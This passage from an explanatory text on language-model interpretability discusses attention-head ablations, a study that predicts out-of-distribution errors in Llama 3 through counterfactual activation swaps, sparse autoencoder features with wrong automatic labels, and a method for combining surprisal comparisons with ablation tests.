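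The heads with the more convincing attention patterns therefore had the smaller measured effect. The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, and Rivière and Trott suggest that their functions overlap. If so, other heads can compensate when one is missing. Disabling increasingly large groups of heads would test this. A head could also attend to the clue without much influencing how the model represents "lamb".

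The researchers repeated the analysis of training on every seed of the smallest model and found the same general development, although some different heads specialised. This is a practical example of underdetermination, because runs with similar performance can organise their parts differently. The study's performance measure also comes from inside the network. It shows how well a model's vectors separate the meanings of "lamb", but not whether disabling a head changes the model's next-word prediction.

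### Predicting errors from internal variables

If knowing a model's internal mechanism tells us more than outside measurements alone, it should help predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They changed input details that should not matter, such as the language or the currency symbol, and tried to predict whether the model's answers would be correct.

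One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A simple algorithm compares the price with each limit and answers "yes" if both comparisons succeed. To find where the network stores such an intermediate result, the researchers used a method that swaps part of the internal activity between two questions:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}.$$

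Here $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the activations for the two questions, and $Q$ selects the directions to swap. Training adjusts $Q$ until the swap changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the base question has a price of 5 and limits of 2 and 8, so the answer is "yes". In the source question, the price is above the upper limit. If the swapped directions hold the result of that comparison, the answer to the base question should change to "no".

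The most successful predictor tested, *counterfactual simulation*, takes the model's intermediate result from a new question and inserts it into questions that the model has already answered correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly, so its answer to the new question is likely to be right.

They compared this with confidence scores, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, and with a *probe*, a classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The probe uses internal information but doesn't identify what role that information plays. The table shows some of the results on altered prompts. Each number is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing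 would give 0.5.

| Task and alteration | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which of two names completes a sentence, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
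| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. Its advantage was largest on tasks with a known algorithm. On unaltered MMLU questions, the best confidence score did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 versus 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of subjects, which have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism.

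The probe did well on familiar prompts for several tasks but often failed when the wording or language changed, so access to internal activity is not enough to predict errors reliably. Some activity in early layers strongly affected the answers but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not the final answer is right.

The comparison does not show that internal methods beat outside measurements in general. Counterfactual simulation runs the model on many combinations of questions, while a confidence score uses only the original output. With the same amount of computation, one could ask the model each question in several ways and check whether the answers agree, without inspecting its internals. The experiments do not include this test, which would be harder for the internal method to beat than a confidence score.

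### When a feature has the wrong label

A component can also respond to the right examples for a different reason than researchers assume. The features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations are one example. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested a public set of these features for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 in each of its 32 layers. A language model had labeled each feature by examining texts that activated the feature.

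They first reproduced the kind of success Anthropic had reported for its own models. A feature in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

A feature in layer 29 also had a label about coffee, but it was active on "coffin" too. When the researchers strongly suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature apparently responds to the letters "coff". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture.

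In the coffin example, the feature's activity was consistent with the effect of suppressing it, and only the label was wrong. A researcher who tested the feature only on texts about coffee could have found both kinds of evidence for the wrong label. Altering a component shows that it has an effect, but researchers still need varied inputs to find out what it responds to.

The effects of amplifying or suppressing a feature also depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Changes in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and changes in late layers often had little influence. Ronge and colleagues write that a coefficient of −1 would cancel a feature's contribution, but they used −20 for the coffin test. Pushing a network that far outside its normal range may reveal little about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

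These examples were selected to show that failures occur, so they do not give a failure rate. They also cover only one model and one set of autoencoders. They still show that an automatically written label is a hypothesis about function that needs testing.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Outside measurements are good for finding where models differ across a large body of text, and experiments on components can show which parts of a model those differences depend on. A study could combine the two, for example to explain why a transformer predicts repeated rare word pairs better than a convolutional model.

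1. **Locate the difference.** Compare the two models' surprisal on the same tokens, check that the gap is larger than the variation between seeds, and confirm it on new text.
2. **Test candidate parts.** Find heads that might be responsible, disable them, and compare the damage with that from disabling similar heads in the same layers.
3. **Check the explanation on new inputs.** Change the text in ways for which the proposed mechanism and its rivals predict different results.

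The second step should measure whether the damage is specific, because disabling an important part can harm every prediction. Let $\delta$ be the increase in surprisal after disabling some heads. The specific effect is

$$\left(\delta^{\text{candidate}}_{\text{repeated}} - \delta^{\text{candidate}}_{\text{other}}\right) - \left(\delta^{\text{control}}_{\text{repeated}} - \delta^{\text{control}}_{\text{other}}\right).$$

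Suppose disabling the candidate heads raises surprisal by 0.90 nats on repeated pairs and 0.10 on other tokens, while disabling the control heads raises it by 0.15 and 0.05. The specific effect is (0.90 − 0.10) − (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.70 nats. If the transformer had been ahead by 0.85 nats on repeated pairs, disabling the candidate heads would remove its whole lead there but barely affect the rest of the text. That would connect the heads to the difference between the two models, not just to the transformer's general performance. If disabling single heads does little, the researchers should try disabling groups of them before concluding that the heads are unimportant.

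For the third step, the researchers could replace the first occurrence in each pair with unrelated words of the same length. If the heads work by copying from that occurrence, disabling them should do little harm to predictions of the second one. If the harm is as large as before, the heads must contribute something else, such as knowledge of rare words. The researchers could also move the two occurrences further apart, or use invented names that the models cannot have learned in training. Repeating the component tests on a model trained with another seed would show whether the same mechanism appears there, even if different heads carry it out.
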